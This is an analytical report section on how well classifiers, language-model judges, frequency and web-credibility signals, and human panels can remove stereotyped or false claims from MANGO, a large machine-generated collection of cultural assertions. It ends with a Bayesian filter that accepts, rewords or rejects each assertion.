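The score of 97.3% on WinoQueer sentences is only slightly higher than the 95.6% achieved by a much simpler method, which weighs the words in a sentence and ignores their order. The simpler method does well because King and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each stereotype by replacing a key word. For example, "LGBTQ people are abnormal" became "LGBTQ people are unique" in the neutral version and "LGBTQ people are teacups" in the nonsensical one. A classifier can do well on such sentences by learning which words are insults.

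The sentences about nationalities have a more serious problem. King and colleagues began with 6,781 phrases from SeeGULL and kept only the 690 that raters had found offensive and had agreed were stereotypes. Another language model, Mistral Medium, then expanded each phrase into a sentence. In one, a Zimbabwean terrorist plots to bomb an embassy, while in the neutral version a Zimbabwean activist plans a demonstration. Neither sentence is about Zimbabweans in general. The classifier learns that a nationality followed by "terrorist" signals a stereotype, but MANGO's sentences seldom contain such words, even when they generalise about a people's character.

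Shejole and Bhattacharyya made the dataset StereoDetect to avoid some of these faults. They rewrote StereoSet items as explicit generalisations about people and added stereotypes from WinoQueer. They also included neutral sentences that name a group, which earlier datasets lacked. Some of these are facts from Wikipedia, and others are false versions of those facts, written by GPT-4o. Their best classifier, based on the language model Gemma 2 9B, reached an F1 score of 0.90 for stereotypes.

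On the same test, the HEARTS classifier scored only 0.50. Stereotypes make up 376 of the 1,850 test sentences, so a classifier that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.34. Shejole and Bhattacharyya report that the HEARTS classifier labels "Humans eat food" and "Man went to the mosque" as stereotypes.

StereoDetect acknowledges that its model had an advantage, since the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. Part of the gap also comes from different definitions of a stereotype. StereoDetect has a separate label for biased remarks, many of them about individuals, while such remarks are often labelled as stereotypes in the data behind HEARTS. Testing the StereoDetect model on the HEARTS sentences would help to show whether it generalises better or just follows a different definition.

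Neither definition suits cultural assertions very well. For example, Shejole and Bhattacharyya take from StereoSet the stereotype that Bengalis eat rice and fish every day. In MANGO, this would be an ordinary entry about food, perhaps a little exaggerated. StereoDetect's neutral facts about ethnic and national groups cover things such as currencies, sex ratios and the origin of a name. It has few harmless generalisations about customs for contrast, so a classifier trained on it could easily learn to flag any sentence about what a people eats.

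### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model whether an assertion is a stereotype, without training a classifier. Of the four GPT models King and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 did best, with a macro F1 of 68.1% on the full test set, far below the small classifier's 81.5%. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The highest F1 score for stereotypes was 57%, even when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

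These scores probably understate what a judge can do now. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the prompt for the GPT models did not define "stereotype". Some of the models' errors are also debatable. For example, the test counts it as wrong to find no stereotype in the story about the Zimbabwean terrorist, although one could reasonably argue that the story concerns one man. In *StereoTales*, the newer models' judgments about which associations were harmful agreed fairly well with people's.

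A judge's main advantage is that its instructions are easy to change. The developer can put a definition in the prompt, name the society whose stereotypes matter, and describe what the chatbot is for. A trained classifier would need new labelled sentences for each of these changes.

Breaking the question into parts may also help. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) used models to detect features of wording that indicate how strong a stereotype is. The models were good at recognising how a sentence refers to a group but sometimes had difficulty evaluating its claim about the group. Larger models and prompts with more examples gave better results. For cultural assertions, evaluating the claim is the more important task, because nearly all of them refer to a group in much the same way.

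### Detecting generalisations by their grammar

An audit framework from June 2026 relies on the form of a generalisation instead of its reputation as a stereotype. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, call it FRANZ. It examines several features of a chatbot's reply, including whether the reply generalises about people. For this feature, a language model looks for:

- a word for a group, such as a nationality;
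- a grammatical form that generalises, such as a bare plural ("Italians drink espresso"), a singular with "a" or "the" ("an Italian drinks espresso"), or an adverb of quantity such as "usually";
- a lasting characteristic that the sentence ascribes to the group as a whole.

This approach doesn't need a list of known stereotypes, so it can work for groups that no dataset covers, which is an advantage for a collection like MANGO. Shejole and Bhattacharyya point out that a stereotype classifier has no basis for judging a group absent from its training data, and they recommend that it give no answer in such cases.

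Pawar and colleagues applied FRANZ to about 1.1 million replies from three open models to questions from Reddit communities about seven countries. No more than about 15% of any model's replies contained generalising language. Ministral 3 14B generalised most and Llama 3.1 8B least in nearly all combinations of country and topic. Replies that sounded as if they came from a member of the culture were about as likely to generalise as other replies. A chatbot that writes like a local may therefore stereotype as much as one that writes like an outsider.

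Two people checked a sample of 150 of the judge's labels. They accepted 71% of the "generalising" labels and at least 98% of the "non-generalising" ones. The judge therefore seems to have missed few generalisations, but about three in ten of its "generalising" labels were false positives. The annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

Grammar is more useful for checking replies than for cleaning a collection of assertions. Nearly all of MANGO's entries generalise about a group by design, so the audit might flag most of them. It could not separate advice about tipping from the claim that Velians are deceitful. The results could also depend too much on small changes in wording. "Japanese people don't tip" meets all the criteria, but "tipping is uncommon in Japan" might not be flagged because it describes a practice in a place, although a chatbot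 can misapply either sentence to the same user.

### Screening 167,396 assertions

HEARTS and StereoDetect were tested on benchmark sentences, and FRANZ was tested on chatbot replies. None of them was tested on cultural assertions. Bhatt and colleagues came somewhat closer when they compared the cultural markers in AI-generated children's stories with SeeGULL, but they matched single words and did not test a classifier. We can therefore only estimate how well any of these tools would remove stereotypes from MANGO.

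Suppose that 8% of MANGO's 167,396 assertions are stereotyped. This is an assumption, chosen to be a little above the rate that native speakers found in the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (just under 5%) and well below the share of doubtful ratings in MANGO's own evaluation (at least 20%). Suppose also that a classifier has a recall of 85% and raises a false alarm for 10% of the acceptable assertions. The calculation is then:

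- 167,396 × 0.08 ≈ 13,400 stereotyped assertions, of which the classifier catches about 11,400 and misses about 2,000;
- 167,396 × 0.92 ≈ 154,000 acceptable assertions, of which it wrongly flags about 15,400.

More than half of the 26,800 flagged assertions would be acceptable. The general formula for precision, with π as the share of stereotypes, r as recall and f as the false alarm rate, is

P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

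The same classifier would have a precision of 81% on the HEARTS test set, where π is about 0.34, but 43% on MANGO. Precision is lower on MANGO, even though the classifier is no worse, because acceptable sentences are much more common there, so even a low false alarm rate produces many errors.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumed share of stereotypes.

| Stereotyped share | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
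|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,800 | 500 | 16,400 | 15% |
| 8% | 11,400 | 2,000 | 15,400 | 43% |
| 20% | 28,500 | 5,000 | 13,400 | 68% |

In the 8% case, deleting everything the classifier flags would still reduce the share of stereotypes in the collection from 8% to 1.4%, but it would also delete a tenth of the acceptable assertions. That may be a good tradeoff for a developer who needs only common customs in a few countries.

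The assumed error rates are optimistic, however. On sentences like those in the HEARTS test, they would give a macro F1 of about 87%, higher than the HEARTS classifier achieved even on data similar to its training data. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across cultures. If a classifier flags a sentence about a man going to a mosque, it will probably wrongly flag more statements about Muslims than about Norwegians. Automatic deletion could then remove much of the collection's information about everyday Muslim life.

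People could review the flagged assertions instead. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) takes this approach, with a detector that highlights suspicious sentences in a chatbot's output, shows its confidence and an explanation, and leaves any correction to the user. Nguyen and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers six cents per assertion rated. At that price, having one person read each of the 26,800 flagged assertions would cost about $1,600, roughly fourteen times the cost of producing MANGO. A company could afford this, but the reviewers would need to know the cultures, and they would not see the 2,000 stereotypes that the classifier missed.

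A developer could replace the assumptions with measurements by having people from the cultures label a sample of assertions and then running the classifier on it. The sample has to be random. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, which describes how difficult it is to find stereotypes in large bodies of text, used four automatic detectors to assemble a test sample. A stereotype that all four miss may never enter such a sample, so the measured recall will be too high.

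### Flattery, unwelcome facts and context

Even a classifier that reproduces its labels perfectly will have trouble with some assertions. The claim that Bedouins are hospitable, for example, is a flattering generalisation. Shejole and Bhattacharyya count such claims, such as "Asians are good at math", as stereotypes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* estimates that about 59% of StereoSet's stereotypes have positive connotations, so the training data for a classifier trained on StereoSet includes many of them.

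But King and colleagues removed inoffensive SeeGULL phrases such as "Afghans loyal" and "Brazilian tall". They also told GPT-4 to write neutral sentences by replacing negative words with neutral or positive ones. This part of their data therefore trains the HEARTS classifier to label praise for a nationality as not a stereotype. HEARTS and StereoDetect could easily classify the statement about the Bedouins differently because their training data differ.

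A true but unwelcome statement causes the opposite problem. Time-use surveys show that women in Japan do far more housework than men, which someone moving there with a partner might want to know. But the statement resembles a familiar stereotype. The HEARTS data includes "The woman's career is as a housewife" as an example of a stereotype, so its classifier might well flag the statement about Japan. The classifier processes only the sentence and has no access to the surveys.

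For the same reason, an assertion that passes may still be false. StereoDetect gives the same neutral label to facts from Wikipedia and to the false versions that GPT-4o wrote. The doubtful assertion about birthday rituals in Japan contains no insult or familiar stereotype, so a classifier would probably not stop it.

Other assertions, such as the one that people in country A play down their achievements, are harmful only in some uses. A classifier that screens the collection in advance gives such an assertion one score, whatever the chatbot later uses it for. A language model that reads the user's request and the draft reply, as FRANZ's judge does, has the information to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. But it would need different instructions from FRANZ's judge, which checks only whether the reply generalises, and the developer would have to pay to check every reply.

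## Can trust signals remove unsafe statements before deployment?

GPT-3.5 generated MANGO's assertions without naming sources, so a developer can't check who published them, as they could with a sentence on a web page. A classifier that evaluates only the wording can't supply that information either. Nguyen and colleagues propose two trust signals, meaning evidence about an assertion's reliability. One is frequency, the number of times GPT-3.5 produced the assertion in some form. The other is a web search for each assertion, with the sites that carry it ranked by trustworthiness. They tested frequency but not the web search.

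### The most frequent 60,000 assertions

Nguyen and colleagues had crowdworkers rate a sample of 300 assertions from MANGO's 60,000 most frequent, a subset the same size as CANDLE, on the same scales from 0 to 2.

| | All 167,396 assertions | Most frequent 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural relevance | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Stereotype avoidance | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Linguistic accuracy | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Cultures covered | about 11,100 | about 8,100 |

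The MANGO paper concludes that frequency helps to pick out the most significant assertions, but the evidence for stereotypes is thin. Its tests compared each version of MANGO with CANDLE, not the high-frequency subset with the full collection. With 900 ratings per sample and averages this close to the maximum, the standard error of the difference is between 0.02 and 0.04, even if all the ratings are independent, so a gap of 0.04 could be chance.

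The drawback of filtering is clearer, because a developer who keeps only the frequent assertions discards 64% of the collection and loses about 3,000 cultures. These are probably groups that appeared only once or twice in GPT-3.5's output. Some of their members may be better off without a lone assertion that retrieval would select every time, but the others lose whatever accurate information there was.

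### Nine answers from one witness

The assertion about tipping in Japan has a frequency of nine. If nine strangers, each right 70% of the time, independently gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, then starting from even odds, that answer would be about 2,000 times as likely to be right as wrong ((0.7 / 0.3)⁹ ≈ 2,050). But nine outputs from GPT-3.5 all come from the same parameters, so if the model has learned something false, it can repeat the error nine times. In the extreme case, the nine answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability that the answer is right stays at 70%.

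*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well such repetition predicts correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times at the same temperature that MANGO used. More consistent answers were more often correct, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On 77% of the four-option science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Questions about customs may be easier than graduate physics, but MANGO used GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model.

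Filtering by frequency may also keep popular stereotypes, because many people repeat them and a model is likely to generate a claim more readily if it appears often in the training text. The crowdworkers did not find the frequent assertions more stereotyped than the rest, which is some evidence against this, but they may have believed the same stereotypes.

Asking several models instead of one helps less than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of questions with known answers, found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

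If n sources make errors of similar size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then averaging them reduces error only as much as this number of independent sources would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three leading companies on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and fifteen are equivalent to about 1.3. Fifteen people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about four independent people. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

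The same pattern appears for cultural norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted differences between societies on each of 150 everyday scenarios. The two models' accuracy correlated at 0.77, so they tended to do badly on the same norms. If a developer asks Claude to check what GPT wrote about a custom, Claude will often agree with GPT's mistakes.

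### How software rates a website

A web search can bring in evidence from outside the model, if the software can distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. Early search engines relied on links to do this. Google's PageRank scores a page by how many pages link to it and how important those pages are, so the score mostly measures popularity.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried to measure websites' accuracy instead. Their software extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web, such as people's nationalities, and estimated the truth of the facts and the accuracy of the sites together. In a simplified version, every site starts with an accuracy of 80%. The software uses the sites' accuracy to estimate how probable each fact is, resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The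 full method also separates a site's errors from those of the extraction software.

The calculation treats a site with accuracy A as giving the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1 − A) / n. When a site states a value, it therefore multiplies the odds of that value over a rival by

nA / (1 − A)

With ten possible false values, a site that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 40, and one that is right half the time multiplies them by 10. Two of the weaker sites that agree multiply the odds by 100, so together they outweigh the better one. That is reasonable if they reached the answer separately, but badly wrong if one copied the other. Dong and colleagues left detecting copying across the whole web as an open problem.

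The trust scores did capture something that popularity misses. A manual check of 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 found 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

This method works poorly for customs because it assumes that each question has one true answer, as a question about someone's place of birth does. People in one country celebrate birthdays in many ways. A site that carefully described several of them could look less accurate than one that carelessly repeated the most common claim.

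Newer methods learn from expert ratings. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined the text of websites with the links between them and changes over time, using monthly snapshots of more than 40 million sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting experts' scores fell from 0.162 with earlier methods to 0.107. The experts rated 11,520 news sites, so it is unclear how well the scores apply to a recipe blog or an etiquette guide.

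A new site has few links and no reputation, so Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, had a language model judge a site's articles without the site's name. Giving recent articles more weight raised the accuracy of the site's factuality rating from 90% to 95%. This approach is closer to what a developer needs because it uses the content, but only 694 of the 25,141 articles were about food, drink, travel or the home. A developer shouldn't simply ask models which sites to trust, because in an audit by Yang and Menczer (2025), cited by Eldifrawi and colleagues, nine models' ratings of sites correlated at 0.79 with one another but at only 0.50 with those of human experts.

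### Searching for a custom

Razniewski, who also worked on MANGO, later tested a check of this kind on general knowledge in *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026). The study had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared a sample of their claims with Wikipedia and 133 vetted websites. The software searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article's text wouldn't influence the results. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%.

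More claims were unverifiable when the subject was more obscure. GPT-5-mini started from one article and followed its own links outward. One link from the start, 4% of claims were unverifiable, and six links away, 43% were. The share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or less. A search for evidence on MANGO's assertions would probably also leave more of them unverifiable for less documented cultures. A developer who rejects every unverifiable assertion removes those cultures from the collection, but accepting them all keeps the claims the model made up.

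In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot replies. Software that checked the replies' claims against Wikipedia found few of the same errors and flagged many other things, giving it an F1 score of 0.20. With Google Search, the score was 0.12. The low scores are partly to be expected, because many of the marked errors were linguistic, and checking facts cannot detect clumsy phrasing.

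Better searching may not stop a check from approving a doubtful statement that resembles a real custom. For example, a model wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automatic check against CultureBank approved the reply because it seemed to fit a recorded custom, that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. The Korean annotators did not recognise any such desserts. The claim about "symbolic rituals" on Japanese birthdays could pass in the same way, since a search would find accurate pages about shrine visits for children of certain ages.

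### Reliable sites and machine-written pages

Even a site that deserves its good rating can publish a stereotype. The nursing page on pain, for example, came from a major educational publisher. MANGO's full sentence about Bedouins describes them as "known for their nomadic lifestyle, hospitality, and expertise in desert survival". Most Bedouins today live settled lives, but an encyclopedia could still confirm the sentence because it is a claim about their reputation. Software that matches meanings may also count a page as support when the page quotes a stereotype to refute it.

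Some projects check only whether the text is faithful to its source. *CultureScope* (2025) treats the top five Google results for a query such as "eating habits in Spanish culture" as consistently good, and mainly checks that the rewritten text agrees with them. These results include tourism portals, which have an obvious reason to favour colourful customs over typical ones. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) uses more carefully chosen sources, such as the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and has people check that its test questions match the guide's descriptions. But if a guide overgeneralises, the questions will too.

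A text can also be slanted even if its facts are accurate. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about the same subjects from left-leaning, neutral and conservative viewpoints. One version of the article on Malay people had 13 words typical of left-leaning writing and the neutral version had two, but their factual precision was the same, so both would pass a fact check.

The web is also becoming a less independent source for checking AI-generated statements. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites, judged by their links, to 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. It was lower on government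 and university sites, and higher on English pages than on pages in other languages.

If a search for one of MANGO's assertions returns five random pages from the least central sites, there is an 80% chance (1 − 0.725⁵) that at least one contains AI text. Such a page may only repeat what a model learned from the same sources as GPT-3.5, or from MANGO itself. But a local organisation's page may be the best evidence available about a small community. The estimate also includes pages where people used AI to polish their own accounts, which are still testimony. A developer could give more weight to pages archived before 2022, but this risks keeping statements about customs that people have since abandoned.

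### Asking people from the culture

People who live in a culture can spot a claim like the one about black garlic. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students from each of six countries, all born and raised there, judged whether norms written by a model were representative of their country. Each pair agreed at least 90% of the time. Agreement that high is possible even if the students ignored the content, because two people who each approve 95% of statements at random will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Two students are also likely to be similar in age and education.

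A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of approval. If eight of ten panelists approve an assertion, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that would approve runs from about 44% to 97%. If 80 of 100 approve, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Panelists should come from the group the assertion describes, since a national panel may confirm a stereotype about a minority in its own country. They should say both whether the custom is common and whether they would mind a chatbot assuming that they follow it, because people who call a custom common may still mind the assumption.

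Surveys can replace vague approval with a percentage, which shows both that a custom is real and how many people a statement about it misdescribes, but no survey result would make the claim about the Velians safe to use. Surveys also cover few of the 30,000 concepts in MANGO, and models are a poor substitute where survey data are missing. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, GPT-5's estimates of how acceptable people find different behaviours correlated with survey answers at 0.89 in Western societies and 0.78 in African ones.

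Both checks are too expensive to apply to the whole collection. A developer could first run the chatbot on test conversations, then check the assertions that retrieval selects most often.

### A filter with three outcomes

A developer could combine these signals in a filter that accepts, rewords or rejects each assertion:

1. Split the assertion into separate claims. The stored sentence about tipping contains two, that tipping is uncommon and that it can seem rude.
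2. Note whether each claim describes a practice, an expectation or a person's character.
3. Collect evidence from a classifier, from sources that people wrote, from surveys where they exist, and from a panel.
4. Estimate the probability that the claim is unsafe, meaning false or likely to make the chatbot stereotype someone.
5. Accept the claim if that probability is low enough for the intended use. Otherwise, reword it if a narrower version would still be useful, and send the new version back to step 3. Reject the rest.

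How low is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let q be the probability that the claim is unsafe, b the benefit of including it if it is safe, and h the harm if it is not. Leaving it out brings neither benefit nor harm, so including it is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − q)b > qh

Adding qb to both sides gives b > q(b + h), so the developer should admit the claim when

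q < b / (b + h)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For travel advice, where a mistake may cause no more than an awkward moment, harm and benefit might be equal, so the threshold would be 50%. For a system that ranks job applicants, the harm might be 99 times the benefit, so the threshold would be 1%. The same statement can therefore be acceptable in one product and not in another.

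The rule adds up benefits and harms even when they fall on different people. Many travellers may gain a little from a claim about Bedouins while a few Bedouin users bear the harm. Someone who thinks this is unfair can set h higher or reject certain claims regardless of the total, as discrimination law does in hiring.

### Three assertions through the filter

The developer can estimate q by starting from the share of unsafe assertions in the collection and updating it with each signal by Bayes' rule. In this example, all figures are assumed. The initial share is 8%, or odds of 8 to 92, and the classifier from the earlier calculation flags 85% of unsafe assertions and 10% of safe ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an assertion is unsafe by 8.5 (0.85 / 0.10), and no flag divides them by 6. A panel approves 95% of safe assertions and 30% of unsafe ones, so approval divides the odds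 by about 3.2, and non-approval multiplies them by 14 (0.70 / 0.05).

| Assertion | Classifier | Panel | Probability unsafe | Outcome at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping is uncommon in Japan | No flag | Approves | 0.5% | Accept |
| Bedouins are hospitable | Classifiers disagree, so not counted | Divided | 55% | Reword |
| Velians are deceitful | Flag | Objects | 91% | Reject |

The claim that tipping can seem rude goes through separately, because restaurant bills can't confirm it. It needs evidence from waiters or a panel.

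The result for the Bedouins depends almost entirely on the panel. Some members may be proud of the description and others tired of it, and a divided panel counts in the table as a failure to approve. If the panel had approved, the estimated risk would have been 3% and the flattering generalisation would have entered the collection unchanged. The statement could be reworded as "many Bedouin hosts consider it a duty to offer a guest coffee". If the panel approves that version, its estimated risk is also 3%, which is low enough to accept. The sentence about Velians describes no practice that a rewording could keep.

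Multiplying odds in this way is correct only if the signals' errors are independent. A classifier, a second language model and a web page written by a third model may all miss the same stereotype for the same reason, so treating them as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of the estimate. It would be safer to count only the most informative signal and rely on people for the remaining checks.

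### What rewording can repair

A quantity is the most useful addition to a statement if it comes from a survey. A statement such as "In a recent survey, about 60% of people in country A took off their shoes when visiting" gives the chatbot a reason to suggest watching what the host does. "Most people" is vaguer and less helpful. A place, time or occasion also narrows a claim, for example to restaurants in Japan or weddings in one Indonesian province. MANGO's filters discarded assertions about parts of a region, so a developer would have to restore such limits from the evidence.

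Hedges offer less protection against stereotypes. The nursing textbook's entry about Jewish patients was no more acceptable for saying "may", and "can be" could link almost any trait to any group. A hedge is useful when it reflects real variation that the chatbot should ask about. The chatbot may also leave the hedge out of its reply.

Another option is to add a statement that counters the stereotype. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, compared five kinds, which they generated automatically for stereotypes that people had found in offensive posts. For "Scots are drunkards", the options were roughly these:

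- **Individual exceptions:** named Scots who are not drunkards.
- **Group exceptions:** kinds of Scots who are not, such as babies.
- **Another group:** Americans can also be drunkards.
- **People in general:** lots of people can be drunkards.
- **Tolerance:** all groups of people deserve tolerance.

Crowdworkers acting as content moderators chose their two favourite replies to each stereotype. Statements about people in general were the most popular, and statements giving exceptions to the stereotype were the least popular. This fits psychological research in which people treated someone who didn't match a stereotype as a special case and kept believing the stereotype. Many of the exceptions were also wrong. For example, one list of Ethiopians included Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds. But exceptions remained unpopular when Allaway and colleagues left out statements that raters had marked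 incorrect.

The study measured which replies people preferred, but did not test whether any reply changed a belief. Most of the crowdworkers were white or male, unlike most of the groups in the posts. Allaway and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered the work exploratory.

The broadening statements are still a promising model for cultural assertions because they counter the idea that a trait is distinctive. A developer could add to the assertion about Japan that tipping is also unusual in China, or to the one about Bedouins that hosts in many cultures feel obliged to feed a guest. But broadening is a poor remedy for an insult. Adding "lots of people can be deceitful" to the sentence about Velians would put both the accusation and its rebuttal into the prompt, when the developer could simply delete the sentence.

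### What gets past a filter of single statements

The risk of an unsafe prompt grows with the number of assertions in it. If a chatbot receives two assertions at a time and each has a 5% chance of being unsafe, about one prompt in ten will contain at least one unsafe assertion (1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%). A developer who wants to limit the risk to 5% per prompt has to limit it to about 2.5% per assertion.

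Some faults are visible only across the whole collection, such as when almost all the statements about Angola concern oil. Finding them requires counting how often each subject appears and having people who can name what is missing. Automatic judges are weak at spotting omissions even within a single reply. In *JuICE*, the six best models found between 19% and 31% of the places where a reply lacked essential cultural context, their worst result for any kind of error.

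Cultural associations can be just as hard to see. One story in *JuICE* described the scent of jasmine as a pleasant part of an Indonesian city, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. An assertion that jasmine is common in Indonesia could pass every step of the filter and still lead a chatbot to suggest it for the wrong occasion. The filter also cannot control which user receives an assertion or what the model adds to it. For example, GPT-3.5 turned vague birthday rituals into a visit to a shrine.

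Filtering therefore doesn't replace careful evaluation, and both teams behind the large generated collections advise against using them in production without it. Nguyen and colleagues call MANGO the output of a research prototype. Tonga and colleagues warn against treating the contents of their knowledge graph as a formal dataset, and they did not study stereotypes in it systematically. A developer who follows their advice needs values for b and h as well as q, and those have to come from the people who use the chatbot and the people it describes.
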